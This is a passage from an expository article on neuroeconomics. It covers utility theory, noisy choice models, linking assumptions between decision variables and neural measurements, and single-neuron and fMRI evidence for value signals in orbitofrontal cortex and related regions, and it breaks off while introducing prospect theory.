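# Neuroeconomics: linking neural evidence on value and choice to formal decision rules

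## Decision rules, brain measurements and the assumption that links them

Neuroeconomics studies how brains make choices by joining formal models of choice, mostly from economics and psychology, to measurements of neural activity. The field took shape around 2000, when neuroscientists studying decisions borrowed economic models to frame their experiments, and some economists looked for evidence about what happens between an offer and a choice. Rangel, Camerer and Montague (2008), in *Neuroeconomics*, describe its subject as value-based decisions, in which an organism picks among alternatives according to the subjective value it places on them. Examples range from a bee foraging to a person trading shares. Subjective value here means an option's worth to a particular chooser, inferred from that chooser's behaviour.

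Models of choice contain quantities that nobody observes directly. The best known is utility, and another is the noise that makes a person choose differently on different days. Theories of learning add the difference between the reward someone expected and the reward they received. Neuroeconomists ask whether these quantities correspond to anything measurable in the brain, and whether brain measurements can then help to build or test the models.

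### Utility as a ranking

A formal decision rule is an explicit function that maps the options on offer to a choice, or to the probability of each choice. The classic rule in economics is to take the option with the highest utility. A utility function u gives each option a number, such that u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when the chooser prefers x to y. Utility in this sense represents preference, not pleasure, so maximising it just means choosing the option that comes highest in one fixed ranking.

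Nineteenth-century economists explained why diamonds cost more than water by marginal utility, the extra utility of one more unit, which they took to fall as a good becomes more plentiful. Caplin and Dean (2008) trace the later history of this idea in *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*. Vilfredo Pareto argued that the only legitimate comparisons are better than, worse than and indifferent to. Paul Samuelson then pointed out that preferences, like utility, are not observed, and in 1938 he asked what rules a person's choices must obey if that person is maximising some unobserved utility function. His method, revealed preference, infers preferences and utility from observed choices alone.

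Utility maximisation implies that choices satisfy the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. In the simplest case, someone who chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available. Suppose a diner picks soup over salad, salad over pasta, and pasta over soup. No two of these choices reverse each other. But if the diner chooses from all three dishes at once, any pick contradicts an earlier one. Taking the soup, for instance, means passing over pasta, which the diner chose over soup. A diner who satisfies the axiom on every menu behaves like someone with a fixed ranking, so utility maximisation implies nothing further about choice. In practice, people violate the axiom by reversing their choices when an experimenter describes the same options differently or when one option becomes the status quo.

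Only the ranking of the utility numbers matters. If an apple is assigned 3, an orange 2 and a pear 1, then doubling these numbers, adding 5 to them or taking their logarithms leaves the choices unchanged. The claim that the apple beats the orange by as much as the orange beats the pear therefore has no meaning. An ordinal scale like this one only ranks options, while a cardinal scale also makes the size of differences meaningful. Diminishing marginal utility has no meaning on an ordinal scale either, because for any utility function with falling marginal utility, another with rising marginal utility represents the same choices.

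### What risk adds

Choices between gambles restrict the possible utility numbers further. Economists treat a risky option as a lottery, a list of outcomes with their probabilities. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed which conditions a person's preferences must meet for the person to rank lotteries by expected utility, the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The key condition, the independence axiom, is that a person who prefers lottery p to lottery q also prefers a mixture of p with any third lottery r to the same mixture of q with r. The other conditions are that the ranking is consistent and that sufficiently small changes in probability do not reverse a strict preference.

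We can freely choose two utilities, so we set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. A person's indifference point is the trade-off at which they pick either of two options equally often. If they are indifferent between a sure $40 and a coin flip for $100 or nothing, then u($40) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The step from $0 to $40 adds as much utility as the step from $40 to $100, and this comparison is no longer arbitrary. Squaring all the utilities preserves the ranking of sure sums, but it lowers u($40) to 0.25 while the coin flip stays at 0.5, so the rule wrongly predicts that the person will gamble.

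Adding a constant to the utility function u, or multiplying it by a positive constant, leaves every choice under risk unchanged, while any other change to u alters some choices. Utility under risk is therefore cardinal, with an arbitrary origin and scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Marginal utility again has a meaning as the slope of u, and *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* relies on this property to compare the slope with neural responses.

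### When choice is noisy

People do not always make the same choice when offered the same options. Someone offered the same two snacks ten times may choose one seven times and the other three times. A random utility model accounts for this by adding noise to each option's value: U(A) = V(A) + ε(A), where V is the stable value and ε is the noise. The chooser takes the option with the highest total utility.

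With two options, the chooser takes A when V(A) + ε(A) exceeds V(B) + ε(B). Rearranged, this becomes ε(B) − ε(A) < V(A) − V(B). So as long as the noise does not itself depend on the values, the probability of choosing A depends on the values only through their difference. To get a formula, one has to assume a shape for the noise. If the noise terms are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the result is the logit rule:

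P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V(A) − V(B))/s))

Here s sets the amount of noise. If the apple has value 3, the orange has value 2, and s is 1, the person takes the apple with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Values of 103 and 102 give the same probability. Doubling the noise lowers it to 62%, and halving the noise raises it to 88%. Doubling both the values and the noise changes nothing, so we can infer from choices only how large the difference in value is relative to the noise.

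Taking logarithms of the values was harmless earlier, but here it shrinks the difference between them from 1 to about 0.41 and lowers the predicted probability of choosing the better option to 60%. Choice frequencies therefore give some information about how much better one option is, but only if the researcher assumes the right noise distribution. A researcher who assumes a different one will recover different values from the same frequencies.

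The logit rule also implies that no third option can change the ratio between the shares of the first two. Adding a pear with value 1 lowers the apple's share to 67% and the orange's to 24%, but the ratio stays at 2.7 to 1. This implication makes the rule easy to test.

### Dropping the "as if"

For most of the twentieth century, economists could leave open whether people have anything like a utility function in their heads. Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of doing so. In his example, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the equations for the paths of the balls and solved them before each stroke. He doesn't solve them, but the hypothesis predicts his shots very well. Friedman held that a theory should be tested by how well it predicts the behaviour it covers, and that the realism of its assumptions is not a further test. On this view, people need only choose as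 if they consulted a utility function. Whether economics needs more than this is disputed.

Many neuroeconomists make the stronger claim. *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making* (Wu and Glimcher, 2018) sets out an account in which consistent people choose as they do because their brains physically represent value. The units are action potentials per second. Action potentials, or spikes, are the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to other cells. In this account, competition between groups of neurons then selects the option with the highest rate. Because firing rates vary from one occasion to the next, choice should be random in the way that random utility models describe.

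A firing rate has a true zero, so 20 spikes per second is twice 10. Utility has no natural zero or unit, even under risk. Wu and Glimcher therefore accept that neural recordings cannot measure utility itself. They look for activity that varies linearly with expected utility or, where choices reveal only an order, activity that matches that order. They call this activity "subjective value". "Value signal" is a safer name, since it covers any neural activity that varies with subjective value and leaves open whether the activity represents value.

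They also hold that the neural quantity causes choice, so the two should always agree, apart from noise, even when choice violates utility theory. This is true of whatever activity does cause the choice, but we still need evidence that a particular signal in a particular region is that activity.

The evidence so far has not persuaded everyone. Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, note that choice behaviour alone cannot confirm that a value stage exists, and they argue that some shortcuts produce the same choices without ever computing a utility. Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in a commentary on their paper, replies that they overstate how widely such shortcuts apply. He also notes that neural activity varies with subjective value in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), a region of the frontal lobe above the eyes, and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex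 (vmPFC), on the midline, and that damage to these areas disrupts economic choices. He considers this evidence a real advance on saying only that people choose "as if" they computed values.

### Five steps from problem to learning

If the brain does compute values, the computation has to sit somewhere in a longer process. Rangel and colleagues divide that process into five steps:

1. **Represent.** The brain identifies its internal state (such as hunger), the external state (such as a threat) and the possible actions.
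2. **Value.** Each action under consideration receives a value, which ought to predict the benefit that the action will bring.
3. **Select.** The brain compares the values and settles on one action.
4. **Evaluate.** After the action, the brain measures how desirable the outcome was.
5. **Learn.** That measurement updates the other steps, so that later decisions improve.

They present these categories as useful but not rigid. When they wrote, nobody knew whether valuation must come before selection or whether the two run in parallel. Still, the scheme makes testable predictions, such as separate value signals at the time of decision and at the time of outcome, and a value signal for every action under consideration. They found least to report about the representation step. How the brain settles which actions to consider was an open question, and most laboratory tasks bypass it by putting two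 options on a screen.

### What the instruments measure

Single-neuron recording uses a fine electrode inside the brain to detect the spikes of individual cells, with timing accurate to about a millisecond. It is the most direct measure available, but it requires surgery, so most of the evidence comes from monkeys and rodents. A typical study samples a few hundred cells out of many millions.

Functional MRI needs no surgery and works on healthy people. It detects the BOLD signal, a change in blood oxygen that follows neural activity with a lag of several seconds. In *Neuroeconomics Lecture 1*, Dean puts its resolution at about two seconds in time and three-millimetre cubes in space. Each cube holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, so opposite responses from different cells can cancel out.

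Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp. It tracks changes over milliseconds but locates their sources only to within centimetres. It also picks up signals from deep tissue poorly, which is a handicap here because OFC and vmPFC lie on the underside and inner face of the frontal lobe.

In stimulation and inactivation experiments, the researcher changes neural activity and observes the effect on choice. A weak current through an electrode activates cells within a millimetre or so, while a magnetic coil held against the head affects a patch of cortex a centimetre or more across. To inactivate a region, researchers can inject a drug that silences a few millimetres of tissue for an hour or longer, or, mostly in mice, use light to silence genetically modified cells within milliseconds. These interventions can show that a choice depends on a region, which recording alone cannot.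 They are imprecise, however, because silencing one region also disturbs the regions connected to it.

### The linking assumption

No instrument measures utility directly, so a researcher needs a linking assumption, a stated hypothesis about how a variable in a decision rule relates to a neural measurement such as spikes or blood oxygen. The idea comes from research on vision. Movshon (2013) credits Davida Teller, who built on earlier work by Brindley, with giving it a general form in the early 1980s, in which people perceive X whenever a certain set of neurons is in a certain set of states. In neuroeconomics, a choice variable takes the place of X. Schall (2019), writing about models in which evidence accumulates until it triggers a response, says the value of combining them with neuroscience depends on whether model parameters and neural measures map onto each other.

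How much the neural data can show depends on how strong the linking assumption is. The person above has utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 for $0, $40 and $100. If some group of cells fires at 5, 15 and 25 spikes per second for the three sums, the linear link "rate = 5 + 20u" fits perfectly. If the rates are instead 5, 20 and 25, they still fit the weak assumption that the rate rises with value, but they add nothing to the ranking that choices had already supplied. Under the linear assumption, $40 should then have a utility of 0.75, which contradicts the person's gambles. Either the link is curved or the utility function is wrong, and these three rates are not enough to tell which. Spike rates are cardinal, but whether they make utility cardinal depends on the linking assumption. Brain scans need a further link, and Wu and Glimcher assume that the BOLD signal is linearly proportional to average firing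 rates.

Researchers use linking assumptions in two directions. To go from choice to neural activity, they estimate subjective values from behaviour and then search for activity that varies with those values. Most reported value signals come from this procedure. A match does not establish that the activity represents value, because other things vary with value too. A monkey expecting a large drink, for example, is also more alert and quicker to move. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* describes how even a choice between two juices involves seeing the offers, remembering which colour stands for which juice, comparing values and planning an eye movement. Noise or bias could enter at any of these steps, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) does not capture all of them.

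A researcher can also predict choices from recorded neural activity. *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* describes such a model for mice that judge whether a visual pattern has higher contrast on the left or the right. The model uses activity in the left and right visual cortex 75 to 125 milliseconds after the pattern appears, and in the left and right frontal cortex 125 to 175 milliseconds after. One weighted sum of these four measurements gives the evidence for choosing left, and another gives the evidence for choosing right. The model also predicts how choices change when experimenters inactivate parts of the cortex. A signal that only correlates with choice could easily fail this test.

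When people judge visual contrast, the experimenter knows the right answer in advance, but a preference for apples over oranges has no right answer, so people's values can be checked only against their choices. Predicting preferences from value signals therefore requires fitting the link between signals and choices on some choices and testing it on others.

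## How subjective value is measured in neurons and brain scans

In a 2006 experiment, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad had monkeys choose between juices, estimated the juices' values from those choices, and then searched for single neurons whose activity varied with the values. Their method became a model for later single-neuron studies, and laboratories still run versions of the task.

### Pricing one juice in drops of another

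On each trial a monkey sees two offers, say one drop of grape juice on the left and three drops of apple juice on the right, and moves its eyes towards the one it wants. The amounts and sides change from trial to trial. When the amounts are equal, the monkey nearly always takes the juice it prefers, called A, but it chooses the other juice, B, when offered enough extra drops of it.

Suppose that, against one drop of A, the monkey picks a single drop of B on 6% of trials, two drops on half of them and four drops on 94%. The indifference point is two drops, so one drop of A is worth two of B. Researchers usually estimate this figure by fitting a curve to all the choices in a session:

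P(B) = 1 / (1 + (ρ·qA/qB)^η)

Here qA and qB are the numbers of drops on offer, ρ is the relative value of A, and η measures how sharply the monkey switches. The percentages above use ρ = 2 and η = 4. The formula is the logit rule applied to the logarithms of the values, with s = 1/η, so the steepness of the curve depends on an assumption about noise. The indifference point depends much less on that assumption, because any symmetrical noise splits the choices evenly when the two values are equal.

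Researchers can use ρ to express every offer in drops of B. If ρ is 2, q drops of A are worth 2q drops of B. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, note that this scale assumes linear value functions, meaning that three drops are worth exactly three times as much as one. A monkey that is indifferent between one drop of A and two of B may not be indifferent between three of A and six of B, though an experimenter can test this. ρ can also differ between monkeys, and researchers estimate it again in each session.

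### Matching cells to variables

With values in drops of B, several different quantities could account for a cell's firing. Four kinds of trial are enough to pull them apart:

| Offer | Juice chosen | Offer value A | Offer value B | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 1 of B | A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 drop of A or 4 of B | B | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 drops of A or 1 of B | A | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | B | 2 | 6 | 6 |

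Offer value A is the value of the juice A on offer, whether or not the monkey takes it. Chosen value is the value of the juice it takes. The two are equal whenever the monkey takes A, so only trials on which it takes B can separate them. With one drop of A on offer, offer value A stays at 2 while chosen value rises from 2 to 4 to 6 as the amount of B grows. Chosen juice is the type of juice taken, A or B, and it differs between the bottom two rows even though chosen value is 6 in both.

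A hypothetical cell fires at 7, 7, 15 and 7 spikes per second in the four rows. The line "rate = 3 + 2 × offer value A" fits it perfectly. Chosen juice still accounts for 33% of the variation in its rate, offer value B for 30% and chosen value for 27%, because the variables are correlated with one another across trials. A researcher who tested only chosen value in a larger set of trials might well report a significant chosen value signal, so the method depends on comparing many candidate variables.

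Researchers average each cell's activity within several time windows, such as the half-second after the offers appear, and discard cells whose activity does not differ between types of trial. They then regress the remaining responses on each candidate variable. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's candidates included the value of the rejected juice, the difference between the two juices' values, and the sum of those values. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, three variables explained the responses in central OFC significantly better than the alternatives. The activity of offer value cells varied with the value of one particular juice, that of chosen value cells with the value of the juice the monkey took, and that of chosen juice cells with which juice it took. Padoa-Schioppa and his colleagues interpret these groups as the input and output of a decision.

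A cell whose firing varied with the value of apple juice did so whichever side of the screen the juice appeared on, and the responses of chosen value cells did not depend on whether the monkey had to look left or right. This makes it unlikely that the cells were just preparing an eye movement.

The firing rates of chosen value cells can be used to check directly whether the cells follow value or the amount of juice. For example, a cell that fires at 7, 11, 15 and 15 spikes per second in the four rows increases its rate by 4 for each extra drop of A that the monkey takes and by 2 for each extra drop of B. The ratio of these slopes is 2, which matches the relative value in the monkey's choices, even though that value wasn't used to calculate the slopes. A cell whose rate depended only on the amount of juice would have equal slopes for A and B.

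Offer value cells are harder to interpret, because the value of A is twice the number of drops of A, so the two variables fit equally well within one session of this task. Separating them requires offers that also vary in some other way, and Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review several such experiments. Matthew Roesch and Carl Olson found that OFC cells responded in opposite directions to more juice and to a longer wait for it, as they would if they encoded a single measure of worth. Jonathan Wallis and his colleagues found cells whose activity followed the monkeys' own trade-offs between amount and delay, and between amount and effort. Karli Watson and Michael Platt showed that male macaques would give up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and that OFC activity followed the value of this exchange too.

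### Whether the alternative matters

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008) recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex while offering monkeys the same juice against different alternatives. Cells that varied with the value of apple juice did so in the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water. The researchers called this property menu invariance. Without it, the cells' signals could not produce a fixed ranking of the juices.

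Menu invariance matters because of transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A diner who picks soup over salad, salad over pasta and pasta over soup violates it. Fixed values cannot produce this cycle, but values that depend on the menu can. For example, each dish might be worth 3 beside the dish it is chosen over and 2 beside the other, so that soup is worth 3 beside salad but 2 beside pasta. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai therefore suggest that menu invariance in OFC may explain why the choices of people and animals are mostly transitive.

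That explanation works only if choices depend on the activity of these cells. A shopper might take the cheaper of two phones unless their prices are within $30 of each other, and in that case take the better one. Among phones at $300, $325 and $350, each better than the last, this shopper prefers the $325 phone to the $300 one, the $350 phone to the $325 one, and the $300 phone to the $350 one. Because the shopper compares price and quality directly, this cycle of preferences would appear even if some cells assigned each phone a stable value.

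Nathalie Camille and her colleagues found that patients with OFC damage violated transitivity significantly more often than matched controls when choosing between combinations of foods, which is evidence that the region matters for choice. The lesions were typically large, so the effect cannot be attributed to a particular part of OFC, let alone to the offer value cells.

Menu invariance means that a cell's response to one good doesn't depend on which alternative is offered with it, but the same cells rescale their firing when the range of values on offer changes. People systematically violate transitivity under carefully designed conditions, and Padoa-Schioppa and Cai left open whether menu invariance fails under those conditions.

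### Cells that follow more than one variable

Sorting cells into three groups assumes that each cell follows one variable. Assigning every cell to its best-fitting candidate variable produces distinct groups even when the cells follow mixtures of variables. Work on mice has now challenged this assumption.

Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, trained mice to choose between juices offered in varying amounts. In the lateral orbital area they found cells whose activity varied with the value of individual options, the chosen value and the choice itself, much as in monkeys. Unlike in monkeys, the cells were tied to the locations of the offers, so a cell might track the value of the left-hand offer, whichever juice it was.

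Later experiments from the same laboratory recorded from layers 2 and 3 of this area and from layer 5, which lies deeper. The cortex has six layers, which differ in their cell types and connections. The researchers used two-photon microscopy, which images a fluorescent dye or protein that brightens when a cell is active. This method can follow many cells at known depths, but it tracks their activity more slowly than an electrode does. Two odours signalled the offers to the mouse, with the type of odour indicating the juice and its concentration indicating the amount. The researchers assigned one variable to each cell and found that the layers differed in the variables they carried.

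Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex is Agnostic*, reanalysed these recordings without the one-variable rule. Of the 9,347 neurons recorded in 14 mice, 2,708 (29%) responded differently across trial types. For each of these cells, the team started from seven variables: the values of A and B, the values of the offers on the cell's own side and on the opposite side, the position of A, the side the mouse chose and the chosen value.

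Livi and colleagues used LASSO regression, which picks the coefficients that minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the coefficients' total absolute size. The penalty pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, so the number of nonzero coefficients estimates how many variables the cell's activity follows. To set the strength of the penalty, they repeatedly fitted the model to nine tenths of a cell's data and measured its error on the rest. They then used the strongest penalty whose error was within one standard error of the lowest.

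Under this analysis, 48% of the cells followed one variable, 17% two, 14% three and 21% four or more. Because the task variables are correlated, a cell that really follows only the chosen value can also get a coefficient for an offer value, and noise can add or remove other coefficients. Livi and colleagues warn against reading much into the distribution and leave open whether OFC cells truly follow a mix of variables. The most common pair in their data was the value of the offer on one side and the chosen side. These two are hard to separate because a mouse tends to choose the side with the better offer.

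A population of neurons can carry a clear value signal even if its individual cells also respond to other variables. If one cell's firing rate is the value of A plus a response to the left side, and another's is the value of A minus the same response, the responses to side cancel and the sum is twice the value of A. A model of choice therefore depends on whether a set of cells carries the variable, even if no cell carries it alone.

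The new analysis of the old recordings again found differences between layers. Cells in layers 2 and 3 mainly followed the values of the juices, and cells in layer 5 mainly followed the chosen side. A classifier given only a cell's coefficients told the layers apart with 78% accuracy, significantly better than classifiers trained on shuffled labels. Juice values again emerged in the upper layers before the values of the left and right offers emerged in layer 5, by about 300 to 460 milliseconds depending on how the researchers measured the delay. The chosen side appeared first in layer 5, and Livi and colleagues conclude that the competition between options probably takes place there. The analysis shows that the earlier result did not depend on the sorting method, but it is not a replication in new animals. The case for competition in layer 5 also rests on the order in which signals appear,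 and a signal can come first without causing the ones that follow.

### Building a value regressor for a brain scan

Most of the human evidence comes from functional MRI. Researchers often measure how much volunteers value goods in these studies with an auction against chance. A hungry volunteer states the most they would pay for a snack, and a computer then draws a random price. The volunteer buys the snack at that price only if it is at or below their bid. Because the bid affects whether they buy but not the price, the best strategy is to bid what the snack is worth to them. In other studies, researchers fit a utility function to choices, such as those between sums of money at different delays, and use it to calculate each option's value.

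Suppose someone bids $1, $3 and $2 for three snacks that appear in the scanner one after another. The researcher subtracts the average bid, which leaves −1, +1 and 0, and places a spike of that height at the moment each snack appears. To allow for the lag in the BOLD signal, the researcher then smears each spike into the signal's typical shape, which peaks about five seconds later. The result is a predicted time course for a region whose activity rises with value. For each cube of the scan, or voxel, the researcher fits

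signal = β₀ + β₁ × (a snack is on screen) + β₂ × (value time course) + noise

The coefficient β₂ is the extra signal for each extra dollar of value. The researcher estimates it for every voxel in each volunteer, tests whether its average across volunteers differs from zero, and corrects for having run tens of thousands of such tests.

This equation assumes a linear link between subjective value and neural response, but a significant β₂ is only weak evidence for that assumption. The numbers 1 to 5 have a correlation of 0.97 with their logarithms, so a region whose response flattens out at high values would produce a significant β₂ nearly as easily as a linear one. Conclusions about the cardinal scale require a further comparison of how well the linear and logarithmic curves fit the data.

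### What pooled scans have in common

Individual scanning studies are small, and researchers can easily emphasise the regions where they expected to find activity. Meta-analyses guard against this by checking where the reported peaks of activity fall across many experiments. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, pooled 206 studies with 3,857 participants, a median of 17 per study. They counted one outcome as more valuable than another if participants would choose it, and they excluded studies that had inferred the difference in value from the brain data. They also excluded analyses confined to a region chosen in advance, since these would have biased the results towards the expected regions.

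Their statistic was the percentage of studies reporting a peak within ten millimetres of a given point. Among the 200 studies that reported more signal for higher value, it reached 42% in the left striatum (a structure deep in the brain), 23.5% in vmPFC and 13.5% in the posterior cingulate cortex (towards the back of the midline). These percentages measure how consistently studies located an effect, not how large it was. Because the typical study had so few participants, many could have missed a real effect.

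Bartra and colleagues also looked for the opposite pattern, more signal for lower value, which 77 studies reported. These effects clustered in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, and in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. Both regions also showed positive effects more often than chance would predict. They plausibly respond to anything important, whether a large gain or a large loss, so their signal forms a U-shaped curve when plotted against value. Experiments that use only rewards show only the right-hand half of the U, which looks like a value signal. In vmPFC, by contrast, 56% of the studies with positive effects had a peak, against 16% of those with negative effects. The front of the ventral striatum was similar, and both regions responded both during the decision and when the outcome arrived.

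*Informatic parcellation of the network involved in the computation of subjective value* (Clithero and Rangel, 2014) used a stricter definition, including only studies that related brain activity to a graded measure of value and excluding those that simply compared high with low. Across 81 studies, it found the same regions: vmPFC, ventral striatum and posterior cingulate. Rangel's laboratory at Caltech distributes a map of the voxels identified in both meta-analyses, which other researchers can use to define a value region in advance. The agreement is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be, because both teams searched the same database within eight months of each other and drew on much the same literature. Clithero and Rangel could also say little about negative effects, because most of their studies did not report them.

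Human and monkey results do not fully agree. Monkey recordings come mainly from central OFC, while human scans more often find value signals in medial regions, which have different connections. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list several possible reasons. The two species' brains may not correspond region for region, monkeys train for far longer, and the MRI signal from central OFC is often weak or distorted. Medial activity might also partly reflect bodily reactions that accompany value, such as changes in heart rate. Recordings in monkeys also find roughly as many cells that fire less for higher value as cells that fire more, so it is unclear why the blood signal from a mixture of the two should rise with value.

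### A common currency

Choosing between an apple and two dollars seems to require putting both on one scale. In 2012 Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued that the brain does this in a part of vmPFC and the neighbouring OFC, using what they called a neural common currency. They pooled thirteen scanning studies and found that activity peaks for different kinds of reward overlapped there. Bartra and colleagues found the same overlap between money and primary rewards, such as food and drink, in a larger set of studies.

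If one region encodes value in a common currency, its responses to different kinds of reward must overlap, but overlap alone doesn't show that the region uses a common scale. If a volunteer values a snack at two dollars, a region on a common scale should respond equally to the snack and to two dollars. Suppose instead that its signal rises by 0.3 units for each dollar of money and by 0.1 units for each dollar's worth of food. The region would appear in the overlap because both slopes are positive, but choices based on its activity would favor one dollar over a snack worth two. A single voxel could also contain separate groups of cells for food and for money. Clithero and Rangel found some separation at a coarser spatial level, with concrete rewards such as food towards the back of vmPFC and abstract ones such as money towards the front. This is compatible with a shared scale, but that scale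 would have to span different patches of tissue.

Even if equally valued goods produced equal responses, those responses would only correlate with a value that researchers had inferred from choices. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, describes a rival account in which the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) holds a map of the animal's current task, and value is just one feature of that map.

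## Testing utility axioms, prospect theory and discounting on neural data

A signal that rises with value fits almost any theory of choice, since most theories agree that more juice is better than less. Theories make sharper predictions about which different options are worth the same, such as a sure sip of juice and a gamble on a larger one. If a monkey picks the two equally often, a cell that carries subjective value should fire at the same rate for both. This prediction needs only a weak assumption linking firing rate to value, because equal values produce equal rates whether the rate is proportional to value or levels off at high values. An experimenter can therefore find a monkey's indifference points from its choices and check whether the firing rates are equal at those points.

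### The continuity axiom in the amygdala

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for expected utility include continuity, which rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. Under the continuity axiom, there is a probability p between 0 and 1 at which this person is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise:

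pA + (1 − p)C ~ B

Let A, B and C be 0.6, 0.4 and 0.05 ml of juice. Offered a sure 0.4 ml or a gamble between A and C, a monkey will probably take the sure drink if the gamble has a 5% chance of the large one, and take the gamble if the chance is 95%. The axiom implies that at some chance in between, it picks each option half the time. If that chance is 50%, the utility of 0.4 ml lies halfway between those of the other two drinks, as the utility of $40 lay halfway between those of $0 and $100 in the earlier coin flip. A monkey that maximised its average amount of juice would need a chance of 64%, so this one is risk-seeking. Someone who prefers $100 to $10, but would refuse the extra $90 if it carried any risk of death, however tiny, violates the axiom.

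Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, looked for such indifference points in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. They first had two male macaques choose between sure drinks and gambles. Both monkeys switched gradually from the sure drink to the gamble as the chance of the larger drink rose, and were generally risk-seeking.

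In the first set of recordings, the monkeys made no choices. One picture showed the probability of a drink for half a second, and then another showed its size. Of 156 neurons, 27 changed their activity with probability, 39 with size and 10 with both. For each monkey, the researchers picked a sure drink and three gambles, one that the monkey liked less than the drink, one it liked equally and one it liked more. Average activity was lower for the less-liked gamble than for the sure drink, higher for the more-liked gamble, and not significantly different for the equally liked one.

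This comparison is indirect because the responses to the gambles came from cells whose activity varied with probability, while the responses to the sure drinks came from cells whose activity varied with drink size. Putting the two groups on a common scale adds another linking assumption. A nonsignificant difference is also only weak evidence that two responses are equal.

A second set of recordings allowed a more direct test. The same monkeys chose between two options that appeared one after the other, while the researchers recorded 233 neurons. A bar showed the size of each drink, and the monkeys had to learn its probability from experience. While the first option was on screen, the firing rates of 28 cells varied with both size and probability. For each of these cells, the researchers calculated an indifference point, the probability at which its firing rate was the same for a gamble and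 a fixed option. For example, if a cell's rate is 6 + 10p spikes per second for the gamble and 11 for the fixed option, that point is p = 0.5. In 16 of the 28 cells, these points correlated significantly with the monkey's own indifference points across different pairs of options. The average gap between the two was 0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.29, on a probability scale from 0 to 1. So the cells' indifference points were close to the monkeys' on average but often differed widely in a single comparison.

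We learn little about a cell from its compliance with the axiom alone because, as Grabenhorst and colleagues acknowledge, a firing rate that climbs steadily with probability will usually equal the cell's rate for the sure drink at some point. The more informative result is that these points tend to fall where the monkey is indifferent. Grabenhorst and colleagues also argue that signals that comply with the axioms physically implement values and do not just correlate with them, but they did not alter any cell's activity to see whether the choices changed, and a match between the cells' and the monkeys' indifference points is still a correlation.

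The recordings also do little to distinguish between decision rules. The monkeys' choices had already ruled out maximising the average amount of juice. Prospect theory, the main rival to expected utility theory, keeps the continuity axiom, so testing continuity cannot distinguish them. The recordings are more informative about rules that never combine size and probability into one number, such as taking the larger drink unless its odds are much worse. Cells that combine the two quantities count against such rules. But the activity of 72 other cells varied with only one of the quantities while the first option was on screen, as such a rule would require.

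### Indifference curves for pairs of juices

Options can also differ in several ways without any risk. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, offered two macaques bundles that each contained two juices. Economists plot such bundles on a graph, with the amount of one good on each axis, and draw an indifference curve through the bundles that a chooser values equally. For example, one monkey was indifferent between 0.8 ml of blackcurrant juice alone and 0.3 ml of blackcurrant with 0.3 ml of grape. These two bundles lie on the same curve, and the monkey was willing to give up 0.5 ml of blackcurrant for 0.3 ml of grape. The team fitted 30 curves to 545 indifference points.

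A cell that encodes the value of a whole bundle of juices should fire at the same rate for every bundle on an indifference curve, and its rate should rise or fall steadily from one curve to the next. This should hold even when the preferred bundle contains less of one juice than the alternative, which would distinguish the cell from one that tracks only that juice.

The team recorded 694 neurons in OFC, and 441 of them changed their activity during the task. A cell passed the test if its activity varied with the amounts of both juices, changed consistently from one indifference curve to the next and did not vary significantly along any curve. When the alternative was an empty bundle, 139 of 325 cells (43%) passed. Another 68 (21%) failed because their activity also changed along the curves. Many of the remaining cells varied with the amount of only one juice, although their combined activity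 came close to the monkeys' indifference curves.

A noisy cell can pass the third part of the test just because differences in its firing along a curve are too small to detect. The researchers answer that the same analysis was sensitive enough to find differences between curves. Two other results are more convincing. Many of the monkeys' curves bent towards the origin, meaning that a monkey preferred a balanced mixture to either of two lopsided bundles when all three lay on a straight line. One cell also fired more for the mixture than for either lopsided bundle. A weighted sum of the two amounts could not do this, because its value for the mixture always lies between its values for the other two bundles. The team also tested 396 bundles that they had not used to draw the neural curves, and more than 90% of the 585 responses fell within the expected limits.

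They then tested the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference by removing an option. The monkeys chose bundle x most often from a menu of x, y and z, and still preferred it when only x and y were left. Of 56 cells, 30 fired more for x than for y on both menus, although the firing rates of 14 of these 30 differed significantly between the menus.

The monkeys' choices had already shown that they traded one juice against the other, so the recordings ruled out no further decision rules. They did rule out two simple accounts of the orbitofrontal cortex, one in which every cell tracks a single juice and another in which every cell tracks the total amount of juice.

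### Prospect theory's two functions

Tests of the independence axiom can separate expected utility theory from prospect theory, and people often violate that axiom. Wu and Glimcher recount two problems from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory:

- **Problem 1.** Choose between $2,400 for sure and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing.
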